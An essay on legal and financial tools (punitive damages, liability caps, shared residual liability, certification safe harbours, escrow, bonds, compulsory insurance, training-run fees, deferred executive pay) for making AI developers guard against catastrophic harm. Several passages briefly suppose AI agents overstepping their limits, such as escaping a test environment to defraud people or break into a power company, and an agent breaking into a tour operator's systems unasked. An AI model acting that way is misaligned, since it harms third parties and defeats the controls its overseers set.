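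Weil largely concedes the legal point when it comes to judges. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. In the AXRP interview, Weil said courts were unlikely to change course, noting that they had not followed similar advice from two better-known scholars, Polinsky and Shavell. He would prefer that legislatures change the rule. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which should ease the due process concern.

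Weil argues that juries' estimates of the risk can be noisy as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Regulators would also have to estimate the risk, but before seeing the system fail.

The reply holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose one jury in ten awards $20 billion and the rest award nothing. The average award is $2 billion, but a developer with $5 billion pays only $500 million on average. Trout's point about lawyers also still holds. If $20 million of legal work cut the chance of a $2 billion award by five percentage points, it would save $100 million on average. A safety team would have to match that saving and also persuade a jury that its work had reduced the risk.

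Ramakrishnan raises another problem with liability in general. A company that tests for dangers creates evidence against itself, and proof that it knew of a risk can lead to punitive damages. Weil's plan would increase the damages such evidence can lead to, because the test results would help to set *N*. If the developer had not run the tests, victims would again have to show what the tests would have found.

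### A cap on liability, as in nuclear power

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, favors an approach borrowed from the nuclear industry. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not sue its customers or suppliers. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance for it.

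The cap is less generous to developers than it looks, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay, to $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example. With a cap of $200 billion and compulsory insurance up to that amount, someone would be liable for the whole loss. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge about $2 billion to a developer with the basic programme and $200 million to one with the comprehensive programme. The comprehensive programme would then be the cheapest choice for the developer as well as the best for society. This works only if insurers can offer policies 20 times as large as the largest Weil had heard of.

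Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers much more careful and would only reduce how much AI they built. For some systems, though, building less would be the right response to the risk. Trout would add government cover, paid for by the developers, for losses too big for private insurers.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because nobody can yet write rules to address its worst risks. Regulators can write such rules for nuclear plants because engineers know how to make the plants safe. Weil therefore wants AI developers and their insurers to bear the whole tail risk.

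A liability cap weakens a developer's incentive to limit harm only if the cap is lower than what the developer and its insurers could have paid together. Under a $200 billion cap, a developer would gain nothing by reducing a possible $1 trillion catastrophe to a $300 billion one, but a developer worth $5 billion would gain nothing from that reduction without the cap either. Trout's version, which sets the cap well above the developer's own assets, would probably be better than unlimited liability that nobody can collect.

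### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading AI companies pay whatever part of the bill a developer leaves unpaid. The proposal is based on the state funds that make insurance companies cover the customers of a failed insurer. Riskier companies would owe larger shares.

Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $50 billion. If four rivals had to cover the remaining $250 billion in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would owe $100 billion, $75 billion, $50 billion and $25 billion. If the rival that owed $100 billion had only $60 billion, it would go bankrupt too, leaving another $40 billion for the other three to pay. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt careful companies along with the careless one, so the law would probably have to limit how much each rival owes.

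Friedman hopes that the threat would make the companies watch each other. Whether a company would gain from doing so depends on its share of the bill. Suppose inspecting the riskiest developer costs $30 million and reduces the average unpaid harm by $100 million. The rival with the 40 percent share saves $40 million, so it would pay for the inspection on its own. The other three save $30 million or less, so none of them gains by acting alone. All four would do better to split the cost through a joint inspection body. A developer might also trust such a body with its secrets more than it would trust a competitor.

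The American nuclear industry has such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants and shares good practice, and Trout cites research that found it very effective. After one power company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

Nuclear operators share a bill much like Friedman's, which is an encouraging but inexact precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. But operators also feared that one accident would turn the public against all of them, and they faced a regulator that could step in at any time, so the shared bill may explain only part of their cooperation. They also had much less to gain from beating each other to a new product than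 AI developers do.

The leading companies could also collude. If they agreed to delay their new models by six months, they might reduce the risk of a disaster, but they could charge more for their existing models. An outsider would find it hard to tell which motive was stronger. A joint body could also set tests that a new competitor could not afford.

Friedman thinks existing competition law would allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A narrow exemption seems safer than a broad one. It could let companies share test results and agree on minimum safeguards, while leaving prices and release dates under the ordinary rules. With those limits, joint monitoring seems more likely than collusion, though there is no direct evidence from AI companies.

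The shares might not reward safety. Friedman suggests calculating them from computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Trout criticises the fees for government nuclear cover because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Under Friedman's formula, an AI company could likewise reduce its share by scaling down, but not by testing more. To reward safety, the formula would need to include results from independent safety audits.

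Sharing the bill could also make the responsible developer less careful. The simplest protection is to charge the rivals only after that developer runs out of money. Friedman would allow exceptions, for example if the failing company were close to a major safety breakthrough or if less scrupulous owners might buy its assets. Governments have rescued banks for similar reasons, and those banks took risks partly because they expected to be rescued. Friedman's proposal to treat the rivals' money as a loan would help, provided the company survived to repay it.

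### Protection in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability if they accept more inspection. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined and passed their audits would be protected from claims over harm caused by other people misusing their models.

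The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor would it cover the developer's own use of a model, such as a test in which the model escaped and defrauded people. The tour operator in the earlier example could probably still sue, because the customer had asked for a booking and the agent broke in on its own. But the developer would have an incentive to argue that the customer had misused the agent.

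Ball's case rests on comparing AI to electricity and telephones. If a criminal commits fraud by telephone, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. People will use AI for almost everything, so a developer liable for every misuse would pay for much of the harm people do to one another.

Ball also thinks courts are a poor way to set safety standards. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and he expects that a Western victim would have sued Anthropic regardless of who was most to blame. Only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

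The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because AI developers can monitor how customers use the models they host, while a telephone company does not listen to calls and refuse the criminal ones. Ball himself lists this monitoring among the safeguards that only a developer could take charge of. Protection would also leave some victims with nothing. If a fraudster used a certified model to steal $50 million and then vanished, the victims would have nobody to sue.

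Competition between the private bodies could lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove protection from every developer that body had certified. This threat is credible if the body has certified only one or two developers, but the commission might hesitate if the body has certified most of the industry, because all those developers would lose protection at once.

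Ball would accept a weaker bargain, in which certified developers were protected from small claims but fully liable for catastrophes above a threshold such as $500 million of damage. That version is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, which starts at $1 billion.

California considered a similar bargain. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage unless they had intentionally done wrong, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its backers at Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, planned to bring it back with a different type of legal protection. It became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law creates a voluntary system of independent verification from 1 January, according to the California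 State Senate.

### Dividing the bill between developer, deployer and user

Most harm will involve more than one company. One may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public. In the AXRP interview, Weil said a victim might be able to sue all three, and that the result would depend on how the state divides liability.

Suppose a court finds the developer 60 percent responsible for the tour operator's $5 million loss and the travel company that ran the agent 40 percent responsible. In most states, the tour operator could collect the full $5 million from the developer. The developer would then have to recover $2 million from the travel company. In other states, the tour operator could collect only $3 million from the developer. If the travel company were bankrupt, the developer would lose the $2 million under the first rule, and the tour operator would lose it under the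 second.

Contracts can shift the cost again. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use them to pass liability to smaller businesses, which cannot test or repair the model. Its bill would cancel any contract that makes someone else cover a leading developer's liability. It would also exempt a model's users and the businesses that deploy it from liability. The developers in the chain would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

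Research that Trout reviews supports putting most of the liability on developers, because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. Users can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous. But making the developer solely liable removes an incentive for everyone else to prevent harm. If the travel company could have prevented the break-in by spending $1,000 on restricting what the agent could reach, it should have a reason to do so. Sole liability is therefore easier to justify for catastrophes, which few deployers could pay for anyway, than for losses like the tour operator's.

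### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer publishes the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can run or change a copy. The developer cannot monitor those copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. Ball argues that even a negligence standard would amount to strict liability for these models, since a court could always find that keeping the model on the developer's own servers would have been safer.

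Benefits to other people also matter more for these models. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can find weaknesses in software, which would help both attackers and defenders. Suppose publishing it would lead to attacks that cause $100 million of damage, prevent other attacks that would have caused $400 million, and earn the developer $20 million. Publishing would be worthwhile overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $80 million by doing so and would therefore not publish. A court applying negligence could count the $400 million in the developer's favour.

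Weil proposes keeping the developer liable and having the benefits paid for separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In this example, a grant of a little over $80 million would be enough, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce the $100 million of damage. But someone would have to estimate the benefits in time to affect the release.

Some harm from open models can't be covered by any liability rule. If terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of a Meta model, Meta could plausibly be liable. But Weil thinks no court would hold Meta responsible if Chinese developers learned from that model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system then harmed someone. Weil sees this as a reason to consider regulating open models directly.

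### Mortgage lenders after 2008

American mortgage lending after the financial crisis shows the danger of liability that is large and hard to predict. Lenders had sold many of their loans to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and had promised that each loan met certain rules. When loans failed, the two companies checked the loan files and made lenders buy back any loans that had not met the rules, even if that was not why the loan failed.

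Lenders faced a harsher penalty on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The Justice Department sued lenders under the False Claims Act for claiming insurance on loans that broke the FHA's rules. The Act allows triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. JPMorgan Chase settled for $614 million in 2014 and Wells Fargo for $1.2 billion in 2016.

Lenders probably became so cautious because the possible penalty was so large compared with the profit on a loan. If a lender earns $3,000 on a loan and might have to pay three times a $100,000 loss, a 1 percent chance of that penalty wipes out the expected profit. The lender therefore does better to refuse a borrower who is probably sound but whose paperwork is complicated.

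Lenders did tighten their standards a great deal. In 2016 Bai, Goodman and Zhu of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, estimated that lenders would have made about 5.2 million more mortgages between 2009 and 2014, or nearly 900,000 more a year, if they had applied the standards of 2001, before the boom.

Liability caused only part of that. Lenders had just suffered enormous losses, and looking after borrowers who fell behind had become more expensive. The estimate does not separate these causes, so it is an upper limit on the effect of buy-backs and fraud penalties. Some of the loans that were never made would also have defaulted.

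The same arithmetic could stop a useful AI release. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $40 million, bring patients another $300 million in benefits and cause $30 million of harm. If damages equal the harm, the developer releases the model and keeps $10 million. If damages are tripled, it would owe $90 million, so it withholds the model and patients lose the benefits. Weil's punitive damages could have this effect if juries greatly overestimated the risk of catastrophe. Extra liability also raises prices for customers. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that broad strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have, and could cost them more than the added safety was worth.

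The mortgage penalties also led large banks to cut back on FHA loans, and non-bank lenders with less capital took over much of the business. Heavy liability for AI could similarly push risky releases towards companies with few assets to lose, unless the law also required them to carry insurance.

From 2013, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released lenders from many of their buy-back promises once a borrower had paid on time for three years. A developer could likewise be released from liability for everyday errors after a set period without trouble, which would make its costs easier to predict. The same release would make little sense for catastrophes, because a clean record is much weaker evidence there. Three years of payments are a good guide to a borrower's reliability, but in the earlier example, even five years without a disaster raised the chance that a developer was careful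 only from 50 to 51 percent.

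## Escrow, bonds and insurance for AI harm

A court can order a developer to pay only after the harm has happened, and by then the money may be gone. Lawmakers could instead make developers set money aside or buy insurance before they release a system. That would help victims collect, but it would make an overconfident developer more careful only if someone else judged the risk.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains the limit on what Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer would spend on safety. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 court judgment like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. They therefore take too little care, and may also take up a dangerous activity that they should have left alone. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only $100 million.

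Such people also have little reason to insure themselves. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Setting money aside stops a developer from spending it or paying it out to shareholders before the harm appears. But it doesn't always increase what the developer can lose. A company worth $5 billion that moves all of it into escrow still can't lose more than $5 billion. If it instead has to raise another $5 billion from investors to fill the account, those investors could lose that money, so they have a reason to ask how safe the system is.

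| Device | Who holds the money | What releases it | What forfeits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escrow | A third party, such as a bank | The agreed period ends, or the parties meet an agreed condition | A loss or harm that the agreement defines |
| Assurance bond | A regulator holds cash, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer | The company does what it promised | The company fails to do it |
| Insurance | The insurer keeps the premium | Nothing, because the premium is a payment and not a deposit | Harm makes the insurer pay out of its own funds |

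### Escrow in private equity

Private equity funds buy companies with investors' money and sell them some years later. The managers generally take 20 percent of the profit once the investors have received a minimum return of around 8 percent, according to Reinhart's *General Partner Clawback Provisions in Private Equity Agreements*. If a fund pays its managers after each sale, profits on early sales can earn them money that later losses should have cancelled.

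Suppose a fund with no minimum return buys two companies for $100 million each. It sells the first for $200 million, and the managers take 20% of the profit, or $20 million. Two years later it sells the second for $40 million. The fund's total profit is $40 million, so the managers should have received $8 million, and they owe the investors $12 million.

ILPA, an association of investors in these funds, recommends that funds paying deal by deal hold at least 30 percent of the managers' share in escrow. In the example, 30 percent is $6 million, which covers half the debt, and the investors still have to collect the other $6 million from the managers. ILPA therefore encourages funds to make each manager liable for the whole repayment, and wants the clawback to remain in force after the fund closes.

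The conditions for releasing escrowed money vary. Allocations' *Carried interest clawback explained* describes agreements that hold the money until investors have received a stated amount, often their original investment. Any clawback comes out of the escrow first. The escrow doesn't change how much the managers owe, but it makes investors more likely to receive it. Even so, ILPA's own model agreement makes the escrow optional, JD Supra reports.

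A clawback is much easier to trigger in private equity than it would be in AI. The prices at which a fund bought and sold a company are known, and the investors signed the contract. Someone harmed by an AI system may have signed nothing, and the developer may deny that its system was responsible. Whoever held the money would have to wait for a court or regulator to decide. AI also has no final sale after which all the losses are known, so the law would have to set an end date.

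### Bonds for oil and gas wells

The owner of an oil or gas well has to seal it when it runs dry, because an unsealed well can pollute groundwater and leak methane. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small company with old wells may do better to go bankrupt and leave them to the state. Regulators call wells left this way orphan wells.

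Texas makes oil and gas operators post security to guarantee that they will seal their wells, as the lawyer John McFarland explains. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, accepts cash, a bank's letter of credit or a bond from a registered surety company, according to its *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions*. The surety company promises to pay if the operator does not.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas extended this requirement to all operators. The law passed in June 2001 and took effect from March 2002. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, in a month that the Commission had assigned, so Boomhower could compare companies that already had to post security with similar companies that did not yet have to.

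Insurers priced each company's bond based on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many of the smallest companies gave up their licences. The next table uses estimates from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, with years that run from March to February.

| Size of company | Left the industry in 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
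| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule may have led some companies to leave earlier than they otherwise would have, since fewer left in 2003 than in 2001. The smallest 80 percent of companies also cut their output by about 5 percent. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

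Environmental damage fell a lot. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the change and about 3 afterwards. The number of orphan wells per lease also fell by more than two thirds, so fewer departures explain only part of the decline. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of companies. Large companies' violations barely changed, which is what Shavell's theory predicts, because these companies could already have paid for the damage.

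The number of blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent with Louisiana as a comparison. This evidence is weaker because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular companies and had to use statewide figures.

Texas achieved this with bonds that were probably far too small to pay for the clean-up. More recently, the state held $565 million in bonds against a possible cost of $37.9 billion, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. A modest bond could still change behaviour because many of the companies were tiny, with those in the smallest fifth taking in less than about $27,000 a year. A bond equally small compared with the possible harm would be little burden to a large AI developer.

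A common weakness of bonds is that a flat amount doesn't rise with the risk. On federal land, sealing an oil or gas well and restoring the surface costs $71,000 on average, but a company can cover all its wells in a state with a $500,000 bond, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). For a company with 100 wells, that minimum would cover about 7 percent of the cost, although the government can ask for more from companies with a history of violations. Utah requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of being orphaned, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

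Companies can also shed liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that oil and gas wells with little revenue were especially likely to be sold, often to companies that also had little revenue. The new owners produced about as much from these wells but were less likely to seal them. An AI developer could likewise sell a risky model to a company without the assets to pay for any harm it causes. To prevent this, a bond rule for AI would have to hold the seller's bond until the buyer had posted one of equal size.

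### What a $5 billion escrow would cost

Suppose a regulator makes every developer of a powerful model put $5 billion in escrow for three years after release. The developer forfeits the money if the model causes a disaster. If its investors could have earned 10 percent a year on that money and the escrow account pays 4 percent, the escrow costs the developer 6 percent of $5 billion a year. Ignoring compound interest, that comes to about $0.9 billion over the three years, whether or not the model is safe.

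The threat of losing the $5 billion adds little deterrence if the developer underestimates the risk. In the earlier testing example, the developer put the chance of disaster at 1 percent when it was really 5 percent, so it calculated its expected loss as $50 million instead of $250 million.

A flat escrow is mostly a charge for releasing any model, whatever its risk. A developer would hold back a very safe model that would earn $0.8 billion but release a dangerous one that would earn $2 billion. The escrow also gives developers little reason to test. Tests that cut the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent reduce the average forfeit by $0.2 billion, which only matches the cost of the tests. The overconfident developer estimates that saving at $0.04 billion and skips them.

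The result changes if an outsider, such as a regulator, sets the size of the escrow according to the risk. Suppose the regulator requires $5 billion in escrow if the developer skips the tests and $1 billion if it runs them and the results are good. The developer then compares these costs, using its own mistaken estimates of the risk.

| | Skips the tests | Runs the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escrow required | $5 billion | $1 billion |
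| Cost of holding it for three years | $0.9 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Forfeit the developer expects | $0.05 billion | $0.002 billion |
| Cost of testing | $0 | $0.2 billion |
| Total cost, as the developer sees it | $0.95 billion | about $0.38 billion |

The developer is as overconfident as before and may think the regulator is far too worried, but it runs the tests because satisfying the regulator saves it $0.72 billion in holding costs.

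But a tested model can still cause a disaster, and the account would then hold $1 billion for the victims instead of $5 billion. Long holding periods also add to the cost. Holding $5 billion for ten years, the longest period in the European directive for most harm, would cost about $3 billion. Covering the full $20 billion of harm in the testing example would cost $3.6 billion for only three years.

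### What a premium set by an insurer would change

Insurance could cover the full $20 billion for much less, because the insurer doesn't have to lock up the whole sum for each customer. If the premium reflected the true odds and left out the insurer's own costs, it would be 5 percent of $20 billion, or $1 billion, without the tests and $0.2 billion with them. The tests cost $0.2 billion and cut the premium by $0.8 billion, so the developer saves $0.6 billion by testing. The victims have $20 billion of cover in both cases.

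This works even if the insurer doesn't know the exact odds. Testing saves the developer money as long as the insurer thinks it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point, since each point is worth $0.2 billion. If the insurer put the risk at 3 percent without the tests and 1 percent with them, the developer would still run them. But a premium that was too high or too low overall would distort the developer's decision about whether to release the system.

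An overconfident developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, so the law would have to make it compulsory. A developer that puts the risk at 1 percent would value $20 billion of cover at $0.2 billion, or at just $0.05 billion if it has only $5 billion to lose.

Compulsory insurance can also make people more careless, but it can strengthen their incentive to take care if the insurer can see how careful they are. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected loss is $1,000, and cutting the risk to 0.9 percent saves only $100. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, and an insurer who can observe the same reduction in risk lowers the premium by $500.

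If an insurer can't see how careful a customer is, the premium stays the same however careless the customer is, and the insurer pays for the accident. Requiring people to have enough money of their own to cover the harm they cause may then work better. In Shavell's earlier paper, an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer had run a test, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone had taken a bad result seriously.

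### When insurers reduce risk

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurers making an industry safer and of insurers just helping it avoid lawsuits, and tries to explain the difference. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

American car insurers paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. In an American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. Insurers of nuclear plants send in their own engineers, and Trout explains that they share the reports and recommendations with the plants they cover. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, which reduced the companies' liability and left their customers no safer.

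In Trout's account, insurers can help most where companies would otherwise take too little care. That is most likely with rare disasters that hurt strangers, because customers who suffer small, frequent faults can go elsewhere. The insurer also needs a reason and the means to prevent harm. A few large customers are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones. Very large policies help too, because an insurer that could lose billions on a single accident can't wait for accident data. Clear and strict liability also helps because it leaves less to gain from good lawyers.

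Leading AI developers meet the first condition. They are racing each other, and founders of technology companies tend to be optimistic and overconfident. The company that builds the most powerful agents fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Insurers, by contrast, have usually learned to be wary of risks they can't estimate.

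The second condition is only partly met. There are few leading developers, and they can supply plenty of information. But American courts have not settled what developers must pay for, and no strict liability law yet makes prevention cheaper than a good legal defence. Trout also finds that insurers can generally price dangers they have identified but struggle to price those nobody has thought of.

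The largest commercial insurance policies cover a few billion dollars each, and a company can combine several to get at most about $20 billion of cover. Trout argues that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, so the main benefit of insurance for them would be a second opinion on the risk. In 2025 the same bill would probably have bankrupted most AI start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money. The leading start-ups have grown a great deal since then, which strengthens the case for treating insurance as a check on their judgement.

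### AI insurance and its exclusions

At the start of 2026, most AI risks fell under insurance policies that did not mention AI. A developer's general liability policy might pay if an agent built into a machine injured someone, and a cyber policy might occasionally pay if an agent created a security weakness. Insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the losses seen so far, such as those from hallucinations and copyright claims. When a policy's wording is unclear, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

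Insurers were starting to close that gap. They were adding more AI exclusions as losses grew, and Trout cites a November 2025 report that Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI. A few insurers had begun to offer policies that explicitly covered AI risks.

Disasters were already mostly uninsured, because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. If a policy has a limit of $5 million per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 together.

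Trout therefore opposes requiring every AI company to insure against everyday faults. In the 2025 article, Trout recommends compulsory cover only for catastrophes and only for a few major developers, through one specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members would share the cost of claims, which would give them the same reason to watch each other as in Friedman's plan. Competing insurers, by contrast, might charge too little in order to win customers. The law would also stop a developer from using only an insurer it owned, since the developer would then set the price based on its own opinion of the risk.

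The weak point of a mutual is that its owners may all be overconfident. If every leading developer thinks a disaster has a 1 percent chance when the true figure is 5 percent, their mutual could set premiums at a fifth of the right level. Members would still want to inspect one another, but they might all overlook the same danger, so independent experts would need a say in setting premiums.

### Setting a price without loss data

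Insurers normally set prices from past claims, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. But they price hurricane cover using physical models of the damage, and terrorism cover by working through possible attacks. An AI insurer could similarly estimate the chance of each step towards a disaster, such as an agent escaping from a test environment and then breaking into a power company. The model would leave out any route that nobody had imagined.

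In an earlier paper, Trout proposed that a government agency survey experts, including the developers, every year about the chance of particular disasters. To encourage honest answers, the agency would also ask the experts to predict what the others will say, and would reward answers that are more common than predicted. If the group predicted that 15 percent of the experts would put a risk above 5 percent, and 30 percent did, that 30 percent would earn a reward. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

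Developers would want to understate the risk, because higher estimates would raise their fees. Trout suggests excluding a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. A developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals, but the independent experts' answers could outweigh its own.

The survey rewards experts for honesty and effort rather than accuracy, so if they all make the same mistake, the fee will be wrong and none of them will lose a reward. The survey would still help with overconfident release, because the fee would depend on the judgement of many people instead of the one company that wants to release the system. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

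### Small developers and open models

A minimum asset requirement can shut out people who ought to take part. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum is lower than the full harm. A start-up can be shut out because it must have the money before it releases a system but receives most of its income afterwards.

Insurance ties up much less of a small company's money than escrow does if its product is safe. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and its medical model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The start-up could pay a fair premium of $100,000, but it could not put $1 billion in escrow. If the insurer had to spend $2 million inspecting the model, however, the premium would rise to about $2.1 million, and the start-up might have to give up a product worth having.

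In Texas, the companies that left tended to have the worst environmental records, so losing them did some good. Nobody has shown that small AI developers are more dangerous than large ones, and small developers usually can't afford to train the most powerful models. Both of Trout's proposals for compulsory cover apply only to leading developers, which seems right. The main risk of setting a high threshold for compulsory cover is that a cheap model below it might turn out to be dangerous.

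Open-weight models are harder to fit into any of these schemes. Downloaded copies last indefinitely, so three years without a disaster is a poor reason to release an escrow. An insurer can't monitor those copies any better than the developer can, but it could test the model before publication, with its safeguards removed, and charge one premium to cover a fixed number of years. The premium should be low for a model that adds little to what people can already download. A developer that wants to give away a dangerous model might be unable to pay the premium, and would then have to keep the model on its own servers or not release it.

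### Government as last insurer

No fund or commercial policy could cover the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. Governments already back private insurers for terrorism and nuclear accidents, and Trout points out that they end up paying for other disasters whether they plan to or not. A government can't credibly promise to give victims nothing. Developers therefore benefit from a kind of public insurance without paying for it.

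Trout would have the government charge every developer above a set level of computing power a fee for each training run. The fee would be based on the expert survey. In Weil's clinical trial example, a fee equal to the average loss would be $2 billion, the same as the punitive damages, but the developer would pay it before training the model, and it would not depend on a near miss or a jury.

For the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, the fee would work as a tax rather than as insurance, because nobody would be left to pay claims or receive compensation. It would make dangerous training runs more expensive, and the government could spend the money before any catastrophe happened.

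Trout would spend it on safety research, matching developers' contributions and adding much more to projects that several developers support. Under the matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. Developers could abuse this by splitting one contribution among several friendly companies, so the scheme would need checks against fraud.

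Charging for each training run has an advantage over an escrow that starts at release, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

How much the fee would encourage safety depends on what the experts are asked in the survey. Trout suggests tying the fee to computing power and asking how likely a model of a given size is to cause a disaster. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer could reduce it only by training a smaller model. Trout criticises the nuclear fees for the same weakness. In the testing example, the developer would pay the same fee with or without the tests, so it would skip them again. The fee would change that decision only if the experts judged each developer's safeguards and test results.

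## Deferred pay and clawback for people inside AI companies

Leaders of AI companies already wait years for much of their pay. At Anthropic and SpaceX, two developers that sold shares to the public in 2026, leaders lose that pay if they leave too soon, but apparently not if a system they released harms someone. Copying the bank rules would therefore change the reasons leaders can lose pay more than how long they wait for it. The rules would also matter more to senior staff than to founders, who already own so much that losing a bonus would barely affect them.

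### Pay in shares

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). His salary doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026. That year the company also promised him and his sister Daniela, its president, about 2.9 million more shares each, according to Gerut's *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026). These are restricted stock units, which vest, or become shares, only when the holder meets the conditions. The Amodeis' units vest every quarter over several years, as long as both stay at the company.

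At the $83 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's share offering, a founder's units would be worth about $244 million. But each of the seven cofounders holds between 231 and 244 million shares, worth at least $19 billion at the same price. Losing all the units would therefore make a founder only a little over 1 percent poorer. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, though the pledges aren't legally binding. If they plan to keep so little of their wealth, they may worry less about losing some of it.

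SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it merged with Elon Musk's company xAI. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, received $85.8 million in 2025, about 97 percent of it in share options, according to the company's pre-IPO filing, the *S-1/A*. If she stays, her largest grant vests in stages between September 2027 and September 2031, after an average wait of about three and a half years. A British bank can pay part of a senior manager's bonus immediately and the rest after an average of two and a half years, so Shotwell's pay is already more heavily deferred than a banker's.

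Musk's salary is $54,080. In January 2026 the board granted him 1 billion restricted shares. They vest in 15 steps as the company's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if SpaceX has also established a Martian colony of at least a million people. Another 302 million shares depend on market value and on data centres in space. Thanassoulis and Tanaka would limit awards that pay nothing below a threshold and a great deal above it, because such awards can offset the threat of a clawback. The Mars condition is so remote, though, that the larger award may have little influence on when xAI releases a model.

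Less is public about researchers' pay, since companies must publish individual pay only for their top executives. Anthropic's staff hold a lot of shares, though. On the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The limit was 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

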